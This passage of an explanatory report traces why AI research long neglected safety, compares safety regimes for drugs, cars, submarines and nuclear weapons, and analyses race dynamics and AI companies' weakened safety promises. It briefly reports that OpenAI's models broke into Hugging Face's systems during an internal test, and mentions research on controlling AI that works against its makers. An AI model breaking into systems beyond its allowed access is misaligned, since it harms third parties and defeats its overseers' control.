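| 1986 | 81.5 | 170.5 | 252.0 | 68% |
| 1987 | 85.5 | 171.5 | 257.0 | 67% |
| 1988 | 86.0 | 188.0 | 274.0 | 69% |

*A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) describes how the applications came to dominate. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to build up the technology first and find uses for it later. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted specific military uses to drive the research, and Congress would not fund it without concrete objectives and milestones. Cooper largely got his way. Under such a system, managers made progress by meeting milestones, such as getting a vehicle to follow a road, and discovering that the vehicle might fail in fog only delayed the next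 one.

None of the programme's four goals was to find out how these systems might do serious harm or how people could keep control of them. Some engineers probably worked on such questions, but only as part of making a larger project work. An Army vehicle, for example, had to stay out of ditches to be useful. A researcher who wanted to spend a career on Wiener's problem would have needed another sponsor.

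### Dissent over military computing

Some computer scientists objected publicly. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began in 1981 as a discussion among employees of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto who feared that a computer error could start a nuclear war. In 1984, CPSR co-founder Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman attacked Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, can act wrongly in situations their designers did not foresee, so nobody should rely on them for decisions where a mistake could be devastating. As Salisbury notes, they also accused DARPA of "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism" and a tendency to exaggerate.

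The most effective dissenter was David Parnas, a leading software engineer who had long advised the US Navy and did not object to defence work in general. In 1985, he joined a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He resigned that June and explained why in a series of short essays. He argued that the country could never have good reason to trust the software. It would have to recognise and track weapons whose behaviour programmers could only guess at. Nobody could test it under realistic conditions without a nuclear attack, and programmers would have no time to fix faults during one. Parnas added that AI would not help, because its methods produced programs that were even harder to predict.

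His resignation made national news, and software reliability became part of the public argument over missile defence. Other members of the panel disagreed and concluded that engineers could build the software if they divided the system into loosely connected parts. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment took a view closer to Parnas's, warning of a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war.

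Parnas started a debate where Wiener had failed to, although both worried about machines that people could neither fully test nor correct in time. Parnas was writing about a particular system that the government proposed to buy, and he could describe how it would fail. The public already feared nuclear war. Congress could also refuse to pay for the system, so an argument about its reliability might change a decision, whereas Wiener's readers had no comparable decision to make.

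The victory was narrow, however, because the debate concerned one weapons system and did not lead to a programme of research on AI safety. The critics did not cause the decline of Strategic Computing either. Salisbury attributes that decline to budget cuts, including $47.5 million from DARPA's budget after Congress cut defence research in late 1985, and to the failure of the project's AI systems to work outside the narrow settings researchers had built them for.

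### Were the systems too weak to be dangerous?

The best argument in favour of the researchers who ignored the warnings is that AI repeatedly fell short of what its supporters predicted. In 1960, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to replace people in every function in organisations in "much less than 25 years", but 25 years later they still could not. American funding for machine translation largely ended after a critical official report in 1966. Programs that moved toy blocks around a table could not manage cargo in a freight yard, and expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists, failed when knowledge or practice changed. Given this record, warnings of a machine takeover sounded like more exaggeration.

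Early safety research might also have been wasted. As Powell points out, AI researchers later largely abandoned the methods of the 1970s, which relied on symbols and rules, in favour of neural networks, which learn from data. A thorough theory of how to control the rule-based programs of 1972 might not have helped much with a modern chatbot. But at least one of the people giving warnings, Good, had guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use vast artificial neural circuitry.

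A lack of funding is a less convincing explanation. Membership of the main American group for AI specialists grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, according to Communications of the ACM, even though the 1970s are known as an "AI winter" in which money and interest collapsed. Membership doesn't measure research funding, and the best-known laboratories may well have suffered, but a field of that size could have spared a few people to study what might go wrong.

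AI researchers also depended on persuading sponsors that great success was close. Those who believed this had a strong reason to prepare for powerful machines, and those who did not should have told the sponsors. The field benefited when researchers promised great abilities while asking for money, and when they answered critics who raised the dangers by stressing how primitive their programs were, even if few individuals did both.

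A more basic problem is that a system does not have to be intelligent to be dangerous. The weakness of early AI was a sound reason to discount Good's fears about machines that surpassed people, but a poor reason to discount Wiener's, because a crude program can do enormous harm if people put it in charge of weapons and it acts too fast for them to intervene. It was no reason to discount the warnings of Ornstein and Parnas, who feared military software precisely because it was unreliable. By 1983, when DARPA set out to build AI for pilots and naval commanders, the weakness of AI no longer justified dismissing warnings about its military uses.

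Scepticism about I. J. Good's fear of an intelligence explosion persisted for decades. In 2008, Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of researchers, co-chaired by Bart Selman, to consider the long-term future of AI. Members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. In their interim report that August, Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panel was generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. The panel suggested explaining to the public why experts were not alarmed.

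The panel also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. This improved on the Serbelloni statement because it identified work that researchers could begin at once, without waiting for more powerful machines. But AAAI is a professional society, not a major funder of research, so the recommendation came without a budget.

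The panel's scepticism was reasonable on the evidence available in 2009, after half a century of failed confident forecasts. Three years later, a neural network won a major image recognition contest by a wide margin, and the same general approach soon improved speech recognition, translation and game playing. Researchers could no longer assume that a method which worked in one narrow setting would fail in the next. The main reason for waiting had gone, even for those who did not believe a takeover was near. Yet in 2019 the leading machine learning conferences still accepted hardly any papers on safety.

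## How did other dangerous technologies come to put safety first, and how did they slip?

Between 1962 and 1968, while most AI researchers were setting aside Norbert Wiener's warning, the United States adopted much stricter safety rules for medicines, submarines, cars and nuclear weapons. The rules followed accidents in all four cases. Some of the officials who enforced them gained more power than others, and some later lost part of it.

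### Medicines

From 1938, American drug makers had to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. But the company could start selling if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days, so an overworked official could let a drug through by doing nothing. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* describes how Frances Kelsey, one of its medical officers, refused to approve a brand of the sedative thalidomide because the maker's evidence was more anecdotal than clinical.

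In other countries, pregnant women were taking thalidomide for morning sickness. The FDA has published an estimate that more than 10,000 children in 46 countries were born with deformities, many with short or missing limbs. The United States had 17 such births, and only because the company had given the drug to 1,200 doctors without the FDA's knowledge. About 20,000 American patients took it in this unregulated trial, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

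Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about high prices and extravagant advertising. When thalidomide became news, he reintroduced his bill with safety provisions drafted by the FDA, and both houses of Congress passed it unanimously in October 1962. Companies now needed the FDA's approval before they could sell a drug, and had to prove in well-controlled studies that it worked. The FDA got 180 days to decide, and a drug no longer gained approval automatically if the agency didn't respond.

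The contrast between 17 births and more than 10,000 is strong evidence that an official with the power to refuse a drug can save people. But Kelsey refused under the old law, so the contrast is evidence about that law. The new law mattered because the next dangerous drug might have reached a less stubborn official.

### Cars

In September 1966, President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. "Safety is no luxury item, it is no optional extra," he said (LBJ Library, *Remarks at the Signing*, 1966). He pointed out that 29 American servicemen had died in Vietnam over the Labor Day weekend, while 614 people had died on American roads.

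Road crashes had killed more than 30,000 Americans in most years since 1930, so the number of deaths does not explain why Congress acted when it did. The Federal Highway Administration's *President Dwight D. Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* recounts that officials had believed for decades that drivers could learn to be safe and that car makers should set their own rules. The encyclopedia entry *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act* says Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* helped to shift the blame from drivers to vehicles. Congress could regulate a handful of car makers more easily than it could change the habits of millions of careless drivers.

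The figures in FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) make it possible to compare the years before and after the law:

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles | Change in the rate since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 22,194 | 15.77 | |
| 1946 | 31,874 | 9.35 | −41% |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 | −41% |
| 1986 | 46,087 | 2.51 | −54% |
| 2006 | 42,708 | 1.42 | −43% |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 | −16% |

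The death rate fell faster in the 20 years after the law than in the 20 years before it, but not much faster. The later figures are also slightly lower because, since 1976, the count has left out people who die more than 30 days after a crash. But the rate had risen from 4.92 to 5.50 in the five years before the law, so the earlier decline might not have resumed on its own.

NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, with benefits worth $17.3 trillion and costs of about $1 trillion. These figures probably include the effects of some equipment that manufacturers would have fitted anyway. Mashaw and Harfst note in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that the agency's own research attributes much of the fall in death rates to factors other than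 safety technology.

Mashaw and Harfst also describe how the agency's rulemaking weakened. Until 1974 it tried to force carmakers to develop safety features they did not want to build. The industry challenged its rules in court and often won, while judges readily supported recalls of defective cars. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely given up writing rules. When it started again, it mostly required technology that carmakers were already installing. Mashaw and Harfst think that deferring to the industry's timetable may well have led to deaths, citing the long delay over airbags as an example.

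NHTSA never had the FDA's power to approve products before sale, and judges, presidents and Congress openly reduced the power it did have. In January 2026 the agency asked which of its standards were "vestigial". Some may be. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) mentions that rules requiring manual controls can delay self-driving cars.

### Submarines

On 10 April 1963, the USS Thresher, then the US Navy's most advanced submarine, sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board. Nobody knows exactly why, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), delivered to Congress, gives the most likely explanation. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During its last maintenance, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the testing did not delay the vessel, and found 14% substandard.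 At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 joints would have been substandard. One or more probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then shorted the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the pipes carrying the air meant to force water out of the ballast tanks.

The Navy had built the Thresher's reactor to exacting standards and the rest of the submarine to looser ones, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*. Within two months of losing the vessel, it created SUBSAFE, a programme with the narrow aim of keeping water out of submarines and making sure they can surface if it gets in. Before a submarine goes on sea trials, three separate parts of the organisation must agree that it is ready. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, the technical authority sets the standards, and the safety office audits the work.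 Any of them can stop the process until the problem is resolved. They cannot certify a part without a signed test record, however well made it is.

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. It has since lost one, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. At the old rate, about 13 would have sunk in the 40 years before Sullivan testified. He helped to run the programme and had reason to praise it, but a navy cannot easily hide a missing submarine, and NAVSEA, the command responsible for the Navy's ships, later gave the same count. Better designs surely account for some of the difference, since the earlier losses include primitive submarines from the First World War, but the drop is so large that SUBSAFE very probably deserves some credit.

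SUBSAFE slipped too. A review in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success", and staff who had started treating standards as goals rather than firm requirements. The Navy discovered this through audits, without first losing a submarine, and set up a more independent safety office.

It missed a worse problem at the Navy's leading supplier of cast steel for submarines, where the head of metallurgy spent 32 years falsifying results for steel that had failed its strength tests. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) puts the number of affected submarines at 30. A colleague at the laboratory noticed altered test cards in 2017. A system that relies on written evidence is evidently vulnerable to forgery.

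### Nuclear weapons

No accident with a nuclear weapon has caused a nuclear explosion, which made it harder to argue for safer weapons. Jason Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, traces the history in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. The United States had five nuclear weapon accidents in 1950 and more than 30 further accidents and incidents over the next ten years. Crews kept the nuclear material in early bombs apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use. In the late 1950s designers began to seal it inside, so preventing an accidental nuclear explosion depended on switches and sensors.

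In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented a nuclear explosion. On other flights, short circuits and human error had left the same kind of switch in the armed position.

Military officials still told the public that an accidental explosion was "essentially impossible". They also had a serious objection to extra safety devices, because anything that can stop a weapon from going off by accident can also stop it when a commander wants to use it. The Army resisted adding another switch to its missile warheads for this reason. Then bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, contaminating the ground and ice around them. The day after the second crash, the government stopped keeping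 armed bombers in the air around the clock.

Later in 1968, Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set numerical limits. The chance that a fault would set off a weapon was not to exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in any single accident. Engineers at Sandia realised that there had been too few accidents to show whether any weapon met these limits, so they burned components and found that melted circuit boards could connect wires they were supposed to keep apart. They kept the boards in a room to show visiting officials. Within two years they had a new design, with barriers around the detonators and switches that respond only to signals an accident is unlikely to produce.

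Sandia's engineers could only propose this design. The armed forces had to approve changes and Congress had to fund them, which routinely took years and sometimes decades. An expert panel later found that most weapons in the stockpile would still need modification to meet modern criteria, according to *Nuclear weapon safety* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The nuclear weapons establishment had the most precise safety standard of the four cases, but the people who best understood the danger had little power to enforce it.

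The last event Weaver counts as a nuclear weapon accident was in 1980. Keeping the bombers on the ground helped, and safer habits may have helped too. But in 2008, a fire in a Wyoming missile silo went unnoticed for five days.

### Why these reforms came when they did

Visible deaths mattered in three of the cases, but they had far more effect once people also knew what to blame. Americans tolerated road deaths for decades while they blamed drivers. People did not need to be certain of the cause. The Navy never learned exactly what sank the Thresher, but its investigators found enough bad specifications and workmanship to know what to change. Wiener could not point to any deaths or to a specific cause.

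Reformers also benefited from earlier work done for other reasons. When the thalidomide scandal broke, Kefauver already had a bill about drug prices, and the FDA employed a sceptical medical officer. Without them, the outrage might have faded before Congress agreed on a remedy.

Car makers fit some safety equipment partly because injured customers can sue them. The Navy gives the people who design and build its submarines a more direct stake in safety. Many designers and senior managers, including those from the contractors, go to sea on the trials, and 17 of the people who died on the Thresher were civilians. That risk gives engineers a good reason to ask about details such as pipe joints before they sail.

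Each of the more successful programmes also had someone who could refuse approval and was not responsible for the schedule. That person can work within the same organisation, as SUBSAFE's safety office and programme managers do under a single command, which is encouraging for efforts to strengthen companies' internal safety teams. But the Navy both buys and sails its submarines, so it suffers directly if they sink. A company that sells its product to others has less reason not to interfere with its safety office.

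### How safety erodes

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It means that people gradually accept a departure from safety rules because no disaster has yet followed. In Vaughan's account, the managers were competent and sincerely believed the launch was safe. Her idea is an alternative to the theory that accidents happen when greedy managers knowingly risk lives.

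*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) draws four mechanisms from Vaughan and later writers and illustrates them with three disasters. Under *production pressure*, delay becomes so damaging that people who want to wait must prove there is a danger, when those who want to proceed should have to prove there isn't. *False assurance from past success* means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Under *structural secrecy*, specialisation and hierarchy keep information from the people who could act on it, even if nobody is hiding anything. *Weakened independent oversight* occurs when a regulator comes to trust an industry so much that it stops checking for itself.

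Production pressure and false assurance both contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had recorded erosion of the seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made it easier to approve the next launch. Richard Feynman, a physicist who investigated the accident, later compared this reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching in freezing weather. The schedule had already slipped several times, and managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven astronauts.

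At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and part of the reactor core melted. Operators had long dealt with small faults informally, without reporting them, because treating each one as a crisis would have been unworkable. Information that might have warned them was scattered across the organisation, and during the accident they faced contradictory readings that their training had not covered. Of the three cases, this one fits the pattern least well. The best-known explanation, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that some systems are so complex and tightly connected that accidents are bound to happen. Barkett's group calls the two accounts complementary, but they suggest different remedies, because if Perrow is right, better discipline would have had only a limited effect.

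Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, because software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. In a hurry to compete with a new Airbus, Boeing had put larger engines on an old design and used MCAS to compensate for the change in handling. This let it certify the aircraft as a variant and spare airlines costly simulator training. Engineers then gave MCAS more power and made it depend on one sensor, judging each change acceptable by itself. Boeing employees acting on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration did much of the safety analysis, and the agency's managers overruled its own engineers when those engineers objected.

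### Are AI companies drifting?

Barkett and colleagues believe that all four mechanisms are at work in AI companies. The companies compete with each other, and so do their governments. Companies treat good test scores and earlier releases without a catastrophe as evidence that the next model will be safe. Safety teams' concerns may never reach the people who decide on a launch, or may not change their minds. The companies write, carry out and enforce most of the rules that are supposed to restrain them, much as Boeing's staff did. Outsiders struggle to check this work because the necessary expertise comes from building the models.

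The paper's weakness is its choice of cases. Barkett's group picked three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and acknowledges that these cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. If 200 organisations let their standards slide and four have a disaster, a researcher who studies only those four will find drift every time and learn nothing about the other 196. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found similar drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But the more common drift is, the less it helps predict disasters, because most organisations in these industries do not have them.

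The submarine programme adds an example of drift followed by recovery. Its auditors found the complacency of the 1980s in time, so drift does not have to end in disaster if an organisation keeps looking for it and somebody can insist on a correction. This supports the paper's main recommendation, to give safety staff a line of authority separate from the people under pressure to release.

It is also unclear what standard AI companies would be drifting from. NASA had mature procedures and Boeing had 50 years of experience with the 737, but frontier AI companies are young and have never had a strong outside regulator whose oversight could erode. Barkett's group replies that without a mature standard, whatever the industry does becomes the standard. That is a fair description of the situation, which is perhaps worse than drift, but it describes a failure to establish safety rules more than a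 gradual departure from them. Reminding staff of their old standards would not help much if those were also weak.

The paper proposes a way to test its claim. Companies that are learning should revise their safety policies when they discover something about risk, while companies that are drifting should revise them after rivals' launches and make them more permissive. The evidence so far is mixed. Four companies have weakened earlier promises to pause, which looks like drift, but OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in the weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. That is a real difference from NASA, which kept flying after it saw eroded seals, although one slowdown cannot show what OpenAI would do under greater pressure.

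### What AI lacked

Most software has not had to meet safety requirements like those for drugs and submarines. An opinion article in Futurescot argues that the technology industry never built the standards, tests and certification that other branches of engineering have, and made its products safer only when laws or lawsuits forced it to. This is broadly true of software sold by itself. Aircraft software is an exception because it is certified as part of the aircraft, though MCAS shows how badly that certification can go. In this respect, a chatbot is closer to an office program than to an aircraft.

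AI also has no accepted measure of failure comparable to deaths per 100 million miles. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that no legislature or international body has settled how much risk from AI is tolerable, so the industry decides for itself. They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure a risk and let society decide whether to accept it. Society did not always get to decide about nuclear weapons either. Weaver describes an early Pentagon study that simply assumed Americans would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and proposed limiting the chance of an accidental atomic bomb explosion to one in 125 a year.

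Harm from AI is also often harder to trace. Thalidomide caused unusual injuries that doctors could connect with one pill, and an investigator can inspect a damaged O-ring. If a hiring program wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, she will probably never know, and if a chatbot gives a patient bad advice, the harm may be blamed on the illness. Without a clear cause, it is difficult to sue anyone, and it is not obvious to politicians what they should regulate.

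Safety regulation is harder when a technology changes quickly. NHTSA began work on a safety standard for electric cars in 1991, proposed one in 1998 and issued it in 2010, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation*. An AI company would have replaced its models many times in those 19 years.

People who oppose strict rules for AI can use that example too. A standard rushed through in 1991 might have suited batteries that nobody used by 2010, and a premature rule for AI could become outdated even faster. They can add that mistakes with AI are often reversible. The Navy cannot easily replace the steel in a submarine's hull, but a company can correct a chatbot overnight or take it offline. This argument works well for many everyday faults, but it is weaker for a model that anyone can download, because the maker cannot take back the copies,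 and it fails for harms such as a death or a stolen medical record.

The worry about premature rules also applies more to technical standards, such as those for batteries, which require detailed knowledge of the technology, than to rules that make companies show their products are safe. Kelsey did not need to know how thalidomide affected an embryo, because the law required the company to show that the drug was safe and she could see that it had not. Congress could put the same burden on AI companies before anyone fully understands their models. This would delay useful products, and the regulator would need some idea of what counts as adequate evidence. The FDA could ask for clinical trials, which doctors already knew how to run, but no equally trusted trial exists for a general-purpose AI model.

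## Why do competing AI companies hold back on safety?

When Congress required drug companies to prove that their products were safe, it made all of them wait, so careful companies did not lose customers to careless ones. No such rule covers American AI companies. Each decides for itself how long to test a model, and one that waits longer than its rivals can lose customers to them.

Suppose a company finds a fault in a new model and could fix it by delaying the launch for three months, which would cost it $300 million in sales. The fault has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, so fixing it would prevent $1 billion of damage on average. Society as a whole would gain from the delay, but most of the damage would fall on people outside the company. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company only 5% of the damage, the fix is worth $50 million to it, and a manager who considers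 only profit will launch on time.

This is an externality, and it would tempt even a company with no competitors. Competition makes the temptation stronger. A monopolist that waits three months makes most of the missed sales later, whereas a company with rivals may lose those customers for good, along with investors and staff. Waiting may also protect fewer people, because a rival could release a model with the same fault in the meantime. Even executives who care about strangers then have a reason to release the model without waiting. The pressure to cut precautions for fear of losing to a faster rival is usually called "race dynamics".

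The externality and the race need different remedies. A law that made companies pay for the harm they cause would reduce the externality, even for a company with no rivals. An agreement between rivals to wait together would reduce the pressure to race, but they might still agree on a delay too short to protect outsiders.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI development as a game in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

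A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI itself and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level, *s*, equal to its lead in capability divided by the enmity (how much the teams mind losing), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, *s* is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is halved to 0.5, *s* rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

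The leader stops at 0.6 because the runner-up would undercut any higher level of safety. Suppose the leader chooses 0.8. The runner-up is 0.3 behind, so it can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5, which gives it an expected payoff of almost 0.5. If it lets the leader win, it can expect only 0.4 (an 80% chance of a safe AI, which is worth 0.5 to a loser). The runner-up therefore cuts its precautions, and the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead. Once the leader is down to 0.6, the runner-up would have to go below 0.3 to win, and it can expect 0.3 from losing, so it has no reason to cut that far. The most capable team still wins, but competition from the runner-up makes it take more risk.

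In reality, nobody can choose the size of the lead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore draw each team's capability at random and calculate the average risk, depending on what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
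| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The danger grows with the number of teams and with how much they mind losing. More surprisingly, it also grows when teams know more about their rivals' progress. A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. In 2013, the paper could describe AI researchers as close to this state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today's frontier AI companies publish test scores and can try each other's products, so they are much nearer to the last column.

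These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity or score a real company's precautions from 0 to 1. They also depend on strong assumptions. In the game, the first team to finish takes the whole prize, every precaution slows a team down, and each team makes one choice, with no regulators, lawsuits or customers to consider. In the real market, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell leading models, and none of them has shut the others out. But executives who believe that the first company to build a superhuman AI will dominate the rest still have a reason to behave as the game predicts.

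The game also assumes that a disaster hurts every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, so a careful company suffers as much as the rival that caused it. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that the risk is "personal" to unsafe developers, who work faster and avoid the cost of precautions. An engineered epidemic would be closer to the first case, and a leak of one company's customer records to the second. Companies are likely to be more careful about the second kind of harm, because their rivals would not share the loss.

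*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models races in which the winner gains a large advantage and everyone shares any disaster. In these races, the model's players act as if there were no danger, however large the possible disaster. A company that waits risks coming second and is still exposed to a disaster caused by a rival. This result differs from standard investment theory, which gives some reason to expect companies to slow down as the danger grows, because waiting is worth more when a mistake would do more damage.

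*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether racing is in the racer's interest. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. The paper argues that supporters may overestimate the prize, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, the companies are making a mistake they could correct on their own. If the supporters are right about the prize, even a company that fully understood the danger would race, and only an agreement or an outside rule could stop it.

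### When safety sells

The race model leaves out customers, which is a serious flaw. Banks do not want chatbots that insult their clients, and hospitals do not want ones that invent dosages. If safer products sell better, companies will compete to make them, and precautions will sometimes help a company win.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by subject and asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

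| Subject | Papers | Effect on the company's business |
|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts skilled staff and may lead to better systems |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Lets customers use AI where mistakes are costly |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 9 | Helps to satisfy regulators and reassure the public |
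| Honesty | 3 | Makes answers more dependable |
| Power-seeking by AI | 3 | May make AI less useful |
| Designs that are safe from the start | 2 | Unlikely to improve current products |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law and embarrassing leaks |
| Building misaligned models to study them | 1 | May cause alarm, regulation or lawsuits |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Useful, but hard to blame one company for failures |

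An eleventh subject, keeping control of AI that may be working against its makers, had no papers either. The largest group has the clearest commercial value. Researchers first developed training with human feedback as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much better at working out what people want. Within this group, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour ready-to-use methods over more speculative ones, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

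Interpretability fits the commercial explanation less well, because it came second even though few customers can see its benefits. Most of the papers were from Anthropic, and the study suggests that the company's own values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives do. The profit motive cannot fully explain the gaps either, because papers on containing untrusted models are also rare at the main machine learning conferences, where most papers come from outside the frontier companies. University researchers neglected this subject too, although they have no AI products to sell.

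The study is now out of date, and it could not count unpublished work. It suggested that research on models deliberately made misaligned so they can be studied might progress slowly without outside funding. Anthropic has since published a good deal of this research, even though *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that safety's share of the company's research output had fallen.

Commercial motives can also distort the research that companies fund. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies, which want their models to pass, might design tests that look rigorous but are easy. They add that outside testers who depend on these companies for work have a similar incentive. *We have no science of safe AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that current methods often suppress dangerous abilities without removing them, and that companies sometimes present improvements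 in what AI can do as progress on safety.

Safety therefore helps sell a product when customers would suffer without it and can tell whether the product has it. A bank can notice that a chatbot is rude, but it cannot see how closely OpenAI monitors its models during internal tests. Customers' buying decisions also did not protect Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models broke into during one of those tests.

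### Promises under pressure

Safety promises are a useful test of the theory that competition makes AI companies hold back on safety, because companies make them before they become hard to keep. If the theory is right, we would expect companies to weaken the promises that slow them down and to mention their rivals when they explain why.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never came close to receiving the 20%. OpenAI said it was spreading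 the team's work across its research groups to help achieve its safety goals, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had more to do.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's total grew tenfold, OpenAI could keep its word while the team's share fell to 2%. OpenAI apparently broke the promise anyway, which is good evidence that product teams won the argument over scarce chips. It is less certain that they won because of pressure from rivals. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman in November 2023, and the quarrel that followed might have doomed the team even if OpenAI had no competitors.

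Other promises refer to rivals explicitly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar clause, and the company promised to press the US government to regulate if it ever used that clause. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them.

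Anthropic justified its clause by arguing that if a rival has already put the world at serious risk, one more company adds little extra risk. This is reasonable for a harm that can happen only once. If a rival's chatbot has already published the recipe for a weapon, a second chatbot that refuses to repeat it protects few people. But it is a poor argument for harms that grow with the number of systems in use, since two companies' agents can break into more networks than one company's can. The clauses also let each company judge whether its rivals' safeguards are comparable to its own, and if every company had such a clause, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all of them.

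Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an unconditional promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public plan for improving safety. The company said that the science of measuring dangerous abilities had proved more ambiguous than it had hoped, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors were racing ahead.

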